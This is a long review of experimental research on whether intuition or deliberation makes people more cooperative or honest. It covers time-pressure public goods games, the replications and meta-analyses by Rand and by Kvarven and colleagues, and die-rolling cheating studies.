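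*Cooperation in Public Good Games. Calculated or Confused?* (Goeschl and Lohse, 2018) distinguishes two ways confusion could distort the results. Time pressure could confuse people by leaving them too little time to work out the rules, and it could affect people who are already confused differently from people who understand the game. Someone who mistakenly believes that contributing is profitable has no reason to give less after reflection, so many such players would make a real effect harder to detect.

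The slider may have added to the problem. In the original experiments, its pointer started in the middle, and players first saw it on the decision screen. The delay group had time to get used to it, while the time-pressure group had to learn it before time ran out.

Leaving out the people who failed the questions barely changed the result from the 21 laboratories, which became −0.64 points. But players answered these questions after the game and without a time limit, so someone who was confused while deciding could still have worked out the right answers.

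### Paying people to answer in time

Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer designed the experiment in *Is intuition really cooperative?* to deal with both late responses and confusion. They recruited 935 British residents online, few of whom had played such games. Everyone practiced with the slider before reading the rules, and the slider no longer started in the middle. Before deciding, players learned that they would earn nothing more from the task if they broke the time rule.

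With these changes, 90.0 percent of players under time pressure answered within ten seconds, and 92.7 percent of the other group waited as instructed. The average decision took 6.9 seconds in the first group and 32.9 in the second. So few people broke the timing rules that it no longer mattered much whether the analysis included them.

Isler and his colleagues also varied the instructions. One third of the players read the short text from Study 6. Another third read a longer version with formulas and numerical examples, of the kind economists often use. The remaining third read the short text with an on-screen calculator in place of its examples, for trying out different contributions.

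| Instructions | Effect of time pressure, everyone included | 95% confidence interval | Players who answered both questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.44 points | −0.22 to 15.10 | 43.3% |
| Long | −0.49 points | −7.93 to 6.95 | 31.8% |
| Calculator | 4.75 points | −2.81 to 12.32 | 51.4% |

With the short instructions, the confidence interval just includes zero, but a rank-based test of the contributions found a significant difference. Isler and his colleagues had expected the long instructions to make everyone deliberate, leaving time pressure little effect, so they combined the other two versions. This gave an effect of 6.09 points, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 11.48. According to their review, no research group independent of Rand's had previously found that time pressure increased cooperation.

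The evidence is weaker than the study's claim that cooperation "is indeed intuitive". Averaging all three versions gives an effect of about 3.9 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero, so the case for a significant effect depends partly on excluding the long version. There was a reason to exclude it, but the difference between the short and long versions was small enough to be due to chance. The long instructions also confused players more than the short ones did, so the lack of an effect in the long version may have nothing to do with deliberation.

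To find out whether hurrying confuses people, Isler and his colleagues also randomly assigned players to answer the questions about the rules either within ten seconds or after a wait. The two groups did about equally well. This is evidence against confusion as the source of the effect, although many people broke the time rule here too. Only 61.6 percent of the hurried players answered the question about maximizing one's own earnings in time.

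If confusion had produced the effect, it should also have been strongest among confused players. Isler and his colleagues found a significant effect of time pressure only among players who understood the game. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this result, because only players who understand the rules can work out by deliberating that giving does not pay. But the estimates for the two groups were so imprecise that the effect may not have differed between them.

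### The size of the remaining disagreement

The redesigned experiment and the 21-laboratory replication conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A true effect of three or four percentage points would fit Isler's results, and it would also fit the replication if time pressure affected only the third of students who answered in time. With a $4 stake, that effect would be 12 or 16 cents.

Defenders of the social heuristics hypothesis can point out that time pressure increased cooperation in an experiment where nearly everyone complied, and in the competitive version of the game, where the analysis included everyone. Critics can reply that the largest test found no effect, and that the original 15-point gap probably came largely from excluding slow deciders. The critics' case does not support the self-control account, which predicts that people give less under time pressure, because none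 of these experiments found a significant difference in that direction.

People who had to wait and think were still generous. In each of the 21 laboratories, students who had to wait gave on average at least 49.7 percent of what they had, and Isler's players also gave more than half after a delay. Some people misunderstood the game, but contributions in Isler's experiment did not depend on whether players had understood it. Many of those who gave after a delay may therefore be reflective altruists, whom Bear and Rand's model does not allow for, as Myrseth and Wollbrant objected. Isler and his colleagues mention that the habit of cooperating may instead be strong enough to survive half a minute of thought.

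## Whether the manipulations change how people think

Players who wait half a minute before contributing may spend the time weighing the decision or watching the timer. Their choices are evidence about deliberation only if they used the time to deliberate. The same doubt applies to every technique for making people think more or less, so researchers use manipulation checks to measure whether a technique changed people's thinking as intended. For many checks, researchers only ask participants how much they relied on reason, or record how long they took. A more demanding check is to give participants problems that people solve better when they deliberate.

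### A test of 16 techniques

Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, used such problems to compare 16 techniques. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance and randomly assigned 3,667 British adults, recruited online, to 18 conditions of about 200 people each. In one of the two control conditions, people only took the test, and in the other they first wrote four sentences about an object they owned or could see.

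The test had five multiple-choice questions. Three came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and participants had to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 pence, although 10 pence comes to mind first. In the fourth question, participants judged whether "roses are living things" follows from "all living things need water" and "roses need water". It doesn't, although the conclusion is true. In the fifth, they read about a woman who had been a politically active student and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. She is more likely to be a bank teller, because that includes bank tellers who are active in the movement.

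The table gives the average number of correct answers, calculated from the distributions that Isler and Yilmaz report. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the two control groups combined.

| What participants did | Average score out of 5 | How much they said they had reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups | 2.24 | |
| Answered within 10 seconds | 1.64* | Less |
| Answered within 5 seconds | 1.53* | Less |
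| Memorized a pattern of four dots | 1.94* | No change |
| Memorized a pattern of five dots | 1.88* | No change |
| Recalled a success of intuition | 2.16 | Less |
| Followed an instruction to use emotion | 1.44* | Less |
| Waited at least 10 seconds | 2.22 | No change |
| Waited at least 20 seconds | 2.28 | No change |
| Recalled a success of reasoning | 2.35 | No change |
| Followed an instruction to use reason | 2.25 | More |
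| Earned £0.20 per correct answer | 2.53* | No change |
| Explained each answer | 2.55* | More |
| Took short training against errors | 2.75* | No change |
| Took long training against errors | 3.17* | More |

The last two conditions, which the table omits, had people answer each question twice, first in a hurry and then after a delay.

### Time pressure and time delay

Time pressure should limit deliberation, which is slow. It did lower scores, even though only 63 percent of answers met the ten-second limit and 30 percent met the five-second one. But some of the drop came from plain mistakes. The three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test also offered wrong answers with no particular appeal, such as 9 pence for the ball. People under time pressure chose an average of about 0.4 such answers, compared with 0.23 in the control groups.

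Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017), in *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, found a similar problem. They had 120 students make 20 decisions in each of five conditions. One condition allowed three seconds for questions with two options and five seconds for questions that required a typed answer. Some items were trivial, such as multiplying by zero, so that errors on them would reveal guessing or confusion. Under time pressure, nearly all the students could still multiply by zero, but many failed to complete simple visual patterns in time.

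In a social game, guessing can look like a change in generosity. Suppose 30 percent of people would normally cooperate in a yes-or-no game, and a deadline makes one person in five choose at random. Half of the guessers will cooperate, so the total rises to 34 percent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50), and intuition seems to have made people more generous. If 70 percent would normally cooperate, the same amount of guessing lowers the total to 66 percent, and intuition seems to have made people more selfish.

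Deadlines also cause arousal. In *Pupil dilation during memory encoding reflects time pressure rather than depth of processing*, Gross and Dobbins (2021) varied how deeply people processed words they were memorizing and whether they had to respond quickly. Pupil size, which increases with arousal, depended on time pressure rather than depth of processing. A hurried player may therefore be more stressed and less reflective than an unhurried one, and either difference could affect how much she gives.

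Time delay has the opposite weakness, since it gives people time to think but no reason to. Isler and Yilmaz made people wait ten or 20 seconds before submitting each answer, but neither delay improved scores. The ten-second delay hardly slowed people down. Those who had to wait ten seconds per question spent a median of 100 seconds on the five questions, compared with 93 in the control group that only took the test. The 20-second delay raised the median to 139 seconds, but people still did not get more answers right.

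The participants who answered twice did better the second time, but only about as well as the control groups, who answered once. The delay seems to have undone the harm from hurrying without improving performance any further.

If the same is true in economic games, experiments that compare time pressure with time delay are comparing hurried thinking with ordinary thinking. They can show the effect of deliberating less than usual, but not whether deliberating more than usual would make people more or less generous. Isler and Yilmaz make this criticism of research on both the social heuristics hypothesis and the self-control account, including Isler's own earlier experiments. They add that a much longer delay might change decisions made in anger by giving the anger time to fade, although that would change people's emotions and not necessarily their reasoning.

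### Cognitive load

In cognitive load experiments, participants keep something in memory while they decide, which should leave less working memory for deliberation. This works only if the load is heavy enough. Deck and colleagues trace the usual method to George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Someone remembering fewer than seven digits presumably has capacity to spare, yet researchers have treated strings as short as five digits as a high load.

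Participants can also ignore the digits and concentrate on the decision. Deck and colleagues discouraged this by paying $35 for recalling an eight-digit number and $17 for solving a problem. Online participants can photograph what they are supposed to memorize, so Isler and Yilmaz showed the dots only while people held down two keys at opposite ends of the keyboard, which kept both hands busy.

Their dot patterns lowered scores by about a third of a question and, unlike time pressure, did not increase the unappealing mistakes. The five-dot pattern had only slightly more effect than the four-dot pattern. People identified the five-dot pattern correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the four-dot pattern, so it may not have been much harder to remember.

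Deck and colleagues also found that dot patterns had little effect. Memorizing eight digits impaired their students' arithmetic and pattern recognition more, and so did a listening task in which students heard a letter every three seconds and clicked when it matched the one three places earlier. But memorizing digits may interfere with thinking about sums of money in particular. Someone holding 48170326 in memory could find it harder to compare two payments yet be no less reflective in general.

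### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. Experimenters using this idea first give people a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. If the task uses up the resource, people should then be more likely to act on impulse. The technique fails if the task doesn't weaken self-control.

Several groups of laboratories have tested whether it does, using other measures of self-control and no economic games. They report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

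- *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. The effect was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.
- *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) found a significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, and 0.16 after excluding people who might have responded at random.
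- Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. The effect was 0.06 and not significant, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as under the effect they had specified beforehand.

According to Discover Magazine's *The end of ego depletion theory*, Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs defended the theory against the first of these results by objecting that the laboratories had used an unusual depleting task. The article says that other versions were more common, but that the two probably would not have questioned the task if the results had been positive. They planned their own multi-laboratory test, and the 2021 project, which Vohs led, used two different procedures. When Vohs and colleagues included the participants that their rules had excluded, the effect was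 0.08 and statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue.

A small effect may therefore exist, but it is too weak to be useful for studying generosity. If tired participants share as much as rested ones, the tiring task may not have reduced their self-control. If they share less, as in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, researchers still need separate evidence that lower self-control was the reason.

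### Prompts and instructions

In the recall technique, participants write a paragraph about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning led them to a good outcome. The memory is supposed to make them trust that way of thinking in the next task. Rand, Greene and Nowak used this technique in 2012, alongside their time limits. In the comparison by Isler and Yilmaz, neither version changed scores. About a third of those assigned to write the paragraph dropped out, compared with three of the 208 people assigned to describe an object. Heavy dropout can undo random assignment in the same way as excluding latecomers, because the people who stay may be more patient or more conscientious.

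Experimenters can also tell people to rely on emotion or on reason. Telling people to use emotion lowered scores more than any other technique, while telling them to use reason had no effect on scores. Yet people told to use reason reported reasoning much more than the control groups did. People who have just been told to be logical are likely to say they were, so their self-reports are a poor check on whether the instruction worked. Cognitive load showed the opposite pattern, lowering scores without people reporting any less reasoning.

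The emotion instruction has a large effect, but the effect is hard to interpret. People told to answer an arithmetic question with their feelings may stop calculating just because they were told to. In an economic game, they may take the same instruction as a request to be nice. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020) consider this likely in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*.

Kvarven and colleagues also list foreign-language instructions among the techniques for promoting intuition. Participants read the rules in a language they know less well, and the effort could leave less working memory for the decision. But the foreign language could also make their choices more deliberate, by slowing them down or making the words less emotionally vivid. Some people may misunderstand the rules, which is already a common problem in public goods games. Isler and Yilmaz did not test this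 technique, so we cannot tell from their results which of these effects is strongest.

### Training and justification

Debiasing training, which teaches people to avoid reasoning errors, raised scores the most. Participants answered three questions designed to mislead them and learned the correct answer after each. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Another described an introverted man who writes computer programs, chosen at random from 995 lawyers and five engineers, and asked which he was more likely to be. The last asked whether sharks or horses kill more people. In the longer of two versions, participants also read explanations of the errors and summarized in four sentences what they had learned. Both versions ended with an instruction to reflect during the test.

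The training had also worked in an earlier experiment with 1,748 people, reported in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020). That experiment used a different test, with riddles such as "If you pass the runner in second place, what place are you in?" (the answer is second). In both experiments, however, people practiced on trick questions and then took a test of trick questions. They may have learned to look for the trick without becoming more reflective about anything else, as both papers acknowledge.

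Asking people to explain their answers raised scores in both experiments, though much less in the second. In research on ethical behavior, however, a person who has to explain her choice may share money to avoid looking selfish. Isler and colleagues therefore suggest that training may be preferable when the task measures prosocial intentions. Paying for correct answers also raised scores, but this method can't be used in a dictator game because no answer is correct.

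### From puzzles to social choices

A manipulation can change how well people solve puzzles without changing how they treat others. Deliberation helps with the puzzles because there is an error to find. Someone deciding whether to share $10 in a dictator game may already understand her options and have nothing to work out. If so, having to remember eight digits will not change her choice.

Deck and colleagues gave the same students both reasoning problems and choices about money. The students chose between equal payments for themselves and another student and an unequal alternative. In one version, a student could give up between $1 and $4 to raise the other's payment by a larger amount. Digits, the listening task and time pressure all made the students worse at arithmetic and pattern problems, but none significantly changed how often they made this generous choice. Only the dot pattern,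 which had barely affected their reasoning, made them significantly more generous. A technique's effect on the problems therefore did not predict its effect on sharing. The students did become slightly more willing to pay to reduce someone else's earnings, especially while remembering digits, but such choices remained very rare.

The results fit two explanations. Sharing may not depend on deliberation, so disrupting deliberation makes no difference. Or the choices may have been so simple that students could deliberate about them with their remaining capacity, even though they could no longer multiply 7 by 16. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check how people think about the sharing decision itself.

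A technique that fails the puzzle test may still work in games. A delay, for example, might matter more in a game if it gives people time to imagine how the others will feel. A ten-second limit, however, may be weaker in a game than in a puzzle. In a puzzle, people have to read the question and solve it before time runs out. In the time-pressure experiments on cooperation, players read the rules first, and the clock started only when the decision screen appeared, so some may have already made up their minds.

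### Null results from weak manipulations

A weak technique shrinks the measured effect of deliberation, just as missed deadlines do. If deliberating lowers contributions by ten percentage points, but a memory task prevents it in only one player in ten, the groups with and without the task will differ by one point on average. Kvarven and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need at least 50,176 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. With a technique this weak, a study of 200 people that finds no effect provides almost no evidence about deliberation.

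Null results from large studies are more informative, but mainly about the technique. The replication in 21 laboratories showed that telling students to decide within ten seconds, with a timer on the screen, changes average contributions by no more than two or three points. The experiment did not measure how much deliberation the instruction prevented, so it cannot establish that deliberation itself has little effect.

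Supporters of the social heuristics hypothesis or the self-control account can't apply this argument only to results they dislike. If a technique is too weak for a null result to count against a theory, a significant result from a small study using the same technique is also suspect. Kvarven and colleagues point out that when the true effect is tiny, a study of ordinary size can get a significant result only if it greatly overestimates the effect.

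Deck and colleagues' null result for sharing is better evidence than most because the digits demonstrably impaired the same students' reasoning. But each student made only one choice of each kind under each technique, and 120 choices are too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

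## What the pooled cooperation experiments show

Most experiments on intuition and cooperation are too small to detect an effect of a few percentage points, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't correct for weak manipulations or confusing games, and researchers still have to choose which experiments to include. Rand and his critics pooled many of the same experiments and reached opposite conclusions.

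### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

Each experiment gives an estimated effect and a standard error. The effect is the percentage of their money that people contribute in the more intuitive condition, minus the percentage in the more deliberative one. In games with a yes-or-no choice, a cooperator counts as 100 and a defector as 0. The standard error measures how far off the estimate is likely to be because of chance.

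The simplest method assumes that every experiment measures the same true effect. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true effect differ between experiments, as it would if time pressure worked better in some countries than in others. It treats the true effects as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's mean and its variance, τ². Each experiment then has the weight

1 / (SE² + τ²),

where SE is its standard error. Suppose that one experiment has a standard error of two points and another of six. The first counts nine times as much if τ² is zero, but only about twice as much if τ² is 27. When results vary widely, small experiments therefore gain influence, which is a drawback if researchers mostly publish small experiments that found something.

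Heterogeneity is variation in the true effects across experiments. The square root of τ² measures it in percentage points, and I² gives the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain. If heterogeneity is high, the average may describe few of the experiments well.

### Rand's first analysis

In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. People showed 17.3 percent more pure cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition over deliberation, but strategic cooperation did not differ significantly. The strategic games included the ultimatum game, in which Rand counted an offer of half as full cooperation. Three standard tests showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than others.

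The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern. *Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018) adds that the difference between the two kinds of game was larger among people who deliberated, which suggests that intuition is less sensitive to the situation than deliberation is. But the comparison is across separate experiments, and ultimatum games and public goods games differ in other ways besides whether cooperating can benefit the player.

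*Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* reports that deliberation reduced cooperation, which conflicts with the pattern for strategic games. In a stag hunt, cooperating can be in a player's interest because both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. The paper suggests that the type of game may explain the conflict. Rand's strategic games were repeated or sequential, so players could respond to each other's choices, whereas the stag hunt players chose simultaneously and never met the same partner again.

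The 17.3 percent is a proportional increase. In absolute terms, it was about 6.1 percentage points among participants who complied with their instructions and about 4.2 points among all participants, judging from comparisons in the later meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues.

### The larger analysis by Kvarven and colleagues

Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They counted 51 experiments in Rand's analysis, apparently his set on pure cooperation, and kept 44 of them. They then added newer experiments with 13,189 participants, including those run by the 21 replication laboratories. They accepted only public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas played once, for real money, with simultaneous choices. They also included everyone who had failed to comply.

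Promoting intuition raised cooperation by an average of 2.19 percentage points, a statistically significant effect but only about half of Rand's comparable figure. Results of single experiments ranged from −9 to 32 points, and chance explained 38 percent of the variation. The estimated variance of the true effects (τ²) was 27.08, which means about 95 percent of them would lie between −8 and 12 points. The average therefore poorly predicts the result of any new experiment.

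Kvarven and colleagues then compared the techniques. The table gives the effects that their regression implies.

| Technique for promoting intuition | Effect on cooperation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ego depletion | 0.4 |
| Time pressure | 0.6 |
| Cognitive load | 1.3 |
| Recalling a success of intuition | 1.8 |
| Other prompts | 3.2 |
| Instruction to rely on emotion over reason | 15.5 |

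Only the emotion instruction differed significantly from time pressure. The six experiments that used it contributed 7 percent of the participants. Without them, the overall effect fell to 1 point and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.076). Most of the heterogeneity also disappeared, as τ² fell to 4.43 and I² fell from 62 to 20 percent. Much of the apparent inconsistency in the literature therefore came from this one instruction, and there was little sign that the effect varied between populations.

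Promoting intuition could still affect individuals differently. If it made trusting people more generous and distrustful people less generous, every laboratory with a similar mix of the two would find an average effect close to zero.

Some rows of the table are also much less certain than others. The time-pressure estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The estimated difference between cognitive load and time pressure has a margin of about 7.5 points, so load could still have a substantial effect. The "other prompts" row includes instructions in a foreign language, which Capraro regards as a way of weakening intuition.

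### What "use your heart" asks for

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what the experimenter seems to want and provide it. People may take "use your heart" as a request to be nice. According to Kvarven and colleagues, they may also take "use your brain" as advice to calculate and avoid being a sucker. A ten-second limit gives no such hint, because a player who guesses that the study is about speed still can't tell whether the experimenter expects fast people to give more or less.

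In *Affect and prosocial behavior*, Gärtner, Andersson and colleagues (2022) explicitly told some participants how to make their decisions. Following the wording of an earlier experiment by Levine and colleagues, they told one group that many people believe the heart is the part of the body most connected with good decisions, and asked them to rely on it "rather than your brain". A second group read the same text with heart and brain swapped, and a third received no such instruction. The 1,828 Swedish participants then played several games for money and chose how much to give to charity.

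People told to use their hearts behaved more generously overall than people told to use their brains, by 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the gap came from the brain instruction, which lowered generosity by 0.21 standard deviations compared with no instruction. The heart instruction raised it by 0.11, which was not quite significant. The heart and brain groups differed significantly on all six measures except the public goods game.

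Gärtner and colleagues also gave everyone a version of the problem with the two trays of marbles. Without an instruction, 67 percent chose the better odds, compared with 63 percent with the heart instruction and 70 percent with the brain instruction. The brain instruction changed generosity about twice as much as the heart instruction did, but it changed performance on this problem no more than the heart instruction did. This would be expected if people took "use your brain" partly as a hint to look after their own money, although a single problem is a crude measure of how people think.

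Another possibility is that only the emotion instruction makes people rely on intuition. Kvarven and colleagues find this less plausible, noting that there was no prior reason to expect it under the social heuristics hypothesis. The puzzle scores that Isler and Yilmaz collected also count against it, because a ten-second limit lowered them three quarters as much as the emotion instruction did. If both techniques affected cooperation by reducing deliberation, time pressure should have had a large share of the emotion instruction's effect on cooperation, but it had about one twenty-fifth. The comparison is imperfect because a time limit may reduce deliberation less in a game than in a puzzle.

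### How many participants a small effect requires

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To reach it at the conventional 5 percent significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error.

Kvarven and colleagues assume that contributions have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible because many people give everything or nothing. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is 40 × √(2/*n*). For an effect of 1 point, the experiment needs

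1 = 2.8 × 40 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.8 × 40)² = 25,088,

or 50,176 people in total. Because the required number depends on the square of the effect, 1.8 points would need 15,486 people and the 6.1 points from Rand's first analysis only about 1,350.

By the same formula, a typical experiment with 100 people in each group has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a difference must exceed 11 points to be significant. If the true effect is 1 point, any significant result in the predicted direction is at least 11 times the true effect.

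Pooling does not remove the problem entirely. The *p*-value that Kvarven and colleagues report for the 76 remaining experiments implies a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so their analysis could reliably detect an effect of about 1.6 points but not one of 1 point. Its null result rules out an effect as large as the one Rand first reported, but a very small effect could still exist.

### Rand's reply

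After a preprint of their analysis appeared, Rand pooled 91 experiments on pure cooperation in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019), this time including every participant. He found that intuition raised cooperation by 3.1 percentage points. He agreed that emotion instructions had a significantly larger effect than the other techniques, which did not differ from one another. Excluding experiments that used those instructions, his estimate was 1.6 points, still significant (*p* = 0.009).

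Rand attributed the different conclusions mainly to the exclusion of sequential games. He had included, for example, second movers in trust games, who decide whether to return money entrusted to them. A second mover in a one-time game gains nothing by returning money, so the choice fits the definition of pure cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues had excluded such choices because knowing what the other player did can influence them. When they added these choices back under several sets of rules, their estimates without emotion instructions rose to at most 1.8 points and were never significant.

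The two sides disagree more about whether the effect is statistically significant than about its size. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the *p*-values, are roughly −0.1 to 2.1 points for Kvarven and colleagues and 0.4 to 2.8 points for Rand, so they mostly overlap. For a player with $4, the two estimates are 4 cents and 6 cents.

Rand also argued that missed deadlines and confusion about the rules hide a larger effect. If so, experiments with better compliance should find larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues found only a small, nonsignificant relationship between compliance and effect size, both across all techniques and for time pressure alone. This evidence is indirect, since experiments with high compliance differ from the rest in other ways. Evans and Rand put more weight on two experiments that let people practice with the interface first, both of which found that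 deliberation reduced cooperation. Capraro describes another approach, in which players lose money for every second they spend on the decision screen.

The evidence on confusion conflicts. Evans and Rand cite a large study of one-shot games in which time pressure increased cooperation only among participants who understood that keeping the money paid more. The 21 replication laboratories found no effect among participants who understood this.

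### Which differences come from data and which from choices

Kvarven's and Rand's estimates can be put in order of size.

| Analysis | What it includes | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rand, 2016 | Only people who complied | About 6.1 |
| Rand, 2016 | Everyone | About 4.2 |
| Rand, 2019 | Everyone | 3.1 |
| Kvarven and colleagues | Everyone | 2.2 |
| Rand, 2019 | Everyone, no emotion instructions | 1.6 |
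| Kvarven and colleagues | Everyone, no emotion instructions | 1.0 |
| Kvarven and colleagues | Preregistered experiments only | 0.8 |

The drop from 6.1 to 4.2 points comes from changing which participants are counted. Including everyone is better because it preserves random assignment. Kvarven and colleagues reanalyzed data from one of Rand's earlier papers and found that the people who complied differed from those who did not. When Kvarven and colleagues pooled only people who complied, they also found a significant effect, even without the emotion instructions.

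New data probably account for most of the next drop, since both later analyses added many experiments and the largest addition, the replication in 21 laboratories, found no effect. Choices about which experiments to include also played some part. Kvarven and colleagues included experiments that announced the time limit in the instructions, which Rand had left out in 2016 because the announcement might interfere with participants' understanding of the rules. Most of the data from these experiments came from Tinghög's group, whose participants nearly all answered in time.

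Excluding the experiments that used emotion instructions is again a choice, and it roughly halves both later estimates. Kvarven and colleagues separated these experiments from those with other prompts after seeing how widely the results for prompts varied, so the split was not planned in advance. Excluding them is still reasonable, because there are independent grounds to suspect a demand effect, and because a general effect of intuition should also appear with other techniques. The remaining effect is about one or two points, which is too small to support a strong claim that people are cooperative by intuition. It supports the self-control account even less, since that account predicts an effect in the opposite direction.

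### Capraro's theory of self-preservation

Capraro's 2024 meta-analysis covers altruism, truth telling, reciprocity and moral judgment as well as cooperation. In an earlier review, he had explained most of the evidence with a general version of the social heuristics hypothesis. He now proposes that intuition favors heuristics related to the instinct for self-preservation. On this account, people intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, especially when doing so is risky for themselves, and dislike having less than others.

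This list includes neither cooperating nor giving to strangers. In the public goods game with $0.40 each, a player who gives everything while the other three give nothing ends up with $0.20, and the others have $0.60 each. Someone who dislikes having less than others would be reluctant to risk this, so the theory provides no strong reason to expect intuitive cooperation. That fits the small pooled effects better than the idea of a widespread cooperative habit does. Under the theory, people do have an intuitive reason to reject an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, because accepting would leave them with less than the proposer.

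Capraro derived these heuristics from the results they are meant to explain, so new experiments will have to test them. Some of the older results may also reflect demand effects, a risk Capraro raised in the earlier review.

rmrahal (2025) describes a more recent meta-analysis of moral judgment, co-authored with Alina Fahrenwaldt, Jerome Olsen and Susann Fiedler. It combined 731 effects from 139 studies on whether intuition favors following moral rules over sacrificing someone for a greater benefit. The overall effect was significant but small, and rmrahal calls the answer "complicated".

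## Time pressure, honesty and cheating

Lying differs from keeping one's money in a public goods game because a liar has to invent a false answer while already knowing the true one. Many psychologists therefore think the truth comes to mind first and lying takes work. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, cite a meta-analysis of 114 studies and 3,307 people that found large differences in reaction time between lying and telling the truth.

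Other researchers think that temptation comes first, as in the story of the found wallet. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Grace theory" for the view that honesty is intuitive and "Will theory" for the view that it takes self-control. Grace theory predicts that hurrying people will make them more honest, while Will theory predicts that it will make them cheat more.

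### Two experiments with a die under a cup

The best-known evidence for Will theory comes from *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012). First-year students rolled a die under a paper cup with a small hole in the top, so that nobody else could see the result. Each point they reported was worth ten shekels, about $2.50, if they were later drawn at random for payment.

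In Experiment 1, the students rolled three times but had to report only the first roll. The extra rolls gave them an excuse to cheat. Someone who rolled a two and then a five could report the five, a number she had seen, and feel that she had hardly lied. One group had 20 seconds to roll and report, and the other had no limit. In Experiment 2, the students rolled only once, which removed the excuse, and the hurried group had eight seconds. Shalvi and colleagues predicted that hurried people would cheat in both experiments, while people with time would cheat only if they had an excuse.

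Four people in Experiment 1 and two in Experiment 2 missed the deadline and were excluded, which left 72 in each. The average reports were as follows.

| | Time limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: three rolls, ready excuse | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Experiment 2: one roll, no excuse | 4.38 | 3.42 |

A small group's average can differ by chance from the 3.5 expected from honest reports. A single roll has a standard deviation of 1.71, so the average of 36 rolls has a standard error of 1.71 / √36, or about 0.28. An honest group of 36 will average between 2.9 and 4.1 about 95 percent of the time. In Experiment 2, the unhurried group's average is inside this range, while the hurried group's is well outside it.

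The average also gives a rough idea of how many people cheated. Suppose that a share *s* of the group reports a six whatever they roll and everyone else is honest. The expected average is then

3.5 × (1 − *s*) + 6 × *s* = 3.5 + 2.5*s*,

and an average of 4.38 implies that *s* is about 35 percent. If some cheaters add only a point or two to their roll, more people must be cheating.

Shalvi and colleagues checked whether hurried students might have misreported because they forgot the roll or never saw it properly. They paid 13 other students in each setting to remember the number correctly under the same time limit, and 25 of the 26 did. In Experiment 2, hurried students who reported higher numbers felt worse afterward, which hints that the cheaters knew what they were doing. In Experiment 1, where they had an excuse, reports and mood were unrelated.

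The statistical evidence was weak, however. The difference between the hurried and unhurried groups was barely significant in both experiments (*p* ≈ 0.04 and 0.03). In Experiment 2, the gap was 0.96 points with a margin of error of nearly 0.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

The evidence about excuses is even weaker. It depends on comparing the unhurried groups, 3.87 with an excuse and 3.42 without. A gap of 0.45 between groups of this size could easily be due to chance, and the students were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. Experiments that vary excuses without any time pressure give better evidence on whether excuses matter.

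### The replications

Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered replications of Experiment 2 in *Does Honesty Require Time?*. In the first, with 428 participants, time pressure did not increase cheating. The correlation between time pressure and the reported die rolls was 0.05. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about a sixth of a point on the die, compared with nearly a full point in the original. The data were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one.

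In this replication, unlike the original study, the researchers tested participants in large groups, which might make people feel less private or make the time limit feel less pressing. They therefore ran a second replication with 297 people in small groups. The correlation was 0.03, and the data were almost ten times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

Together the replications had ten times as many participants as the original, and their results make it unlikely that the effect is as large as Shalvi and colleagues reported. They did not repeat Experiment 1, so they do not show how time pressure affects people who have a ready excuse.

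In the University of Amsterdam's *Most people remain decent even when under pressure* (2020), Bruno Verschuere, one of the replicators, blames the earlier studies' small samples for the disagreement. He also links the new results to the historian Rutger Bregman's claim that most people are decent. However, the replications found no clear change in cheating in either direction, so they don't support Grace theory, which predicts that hurried people cheat less.

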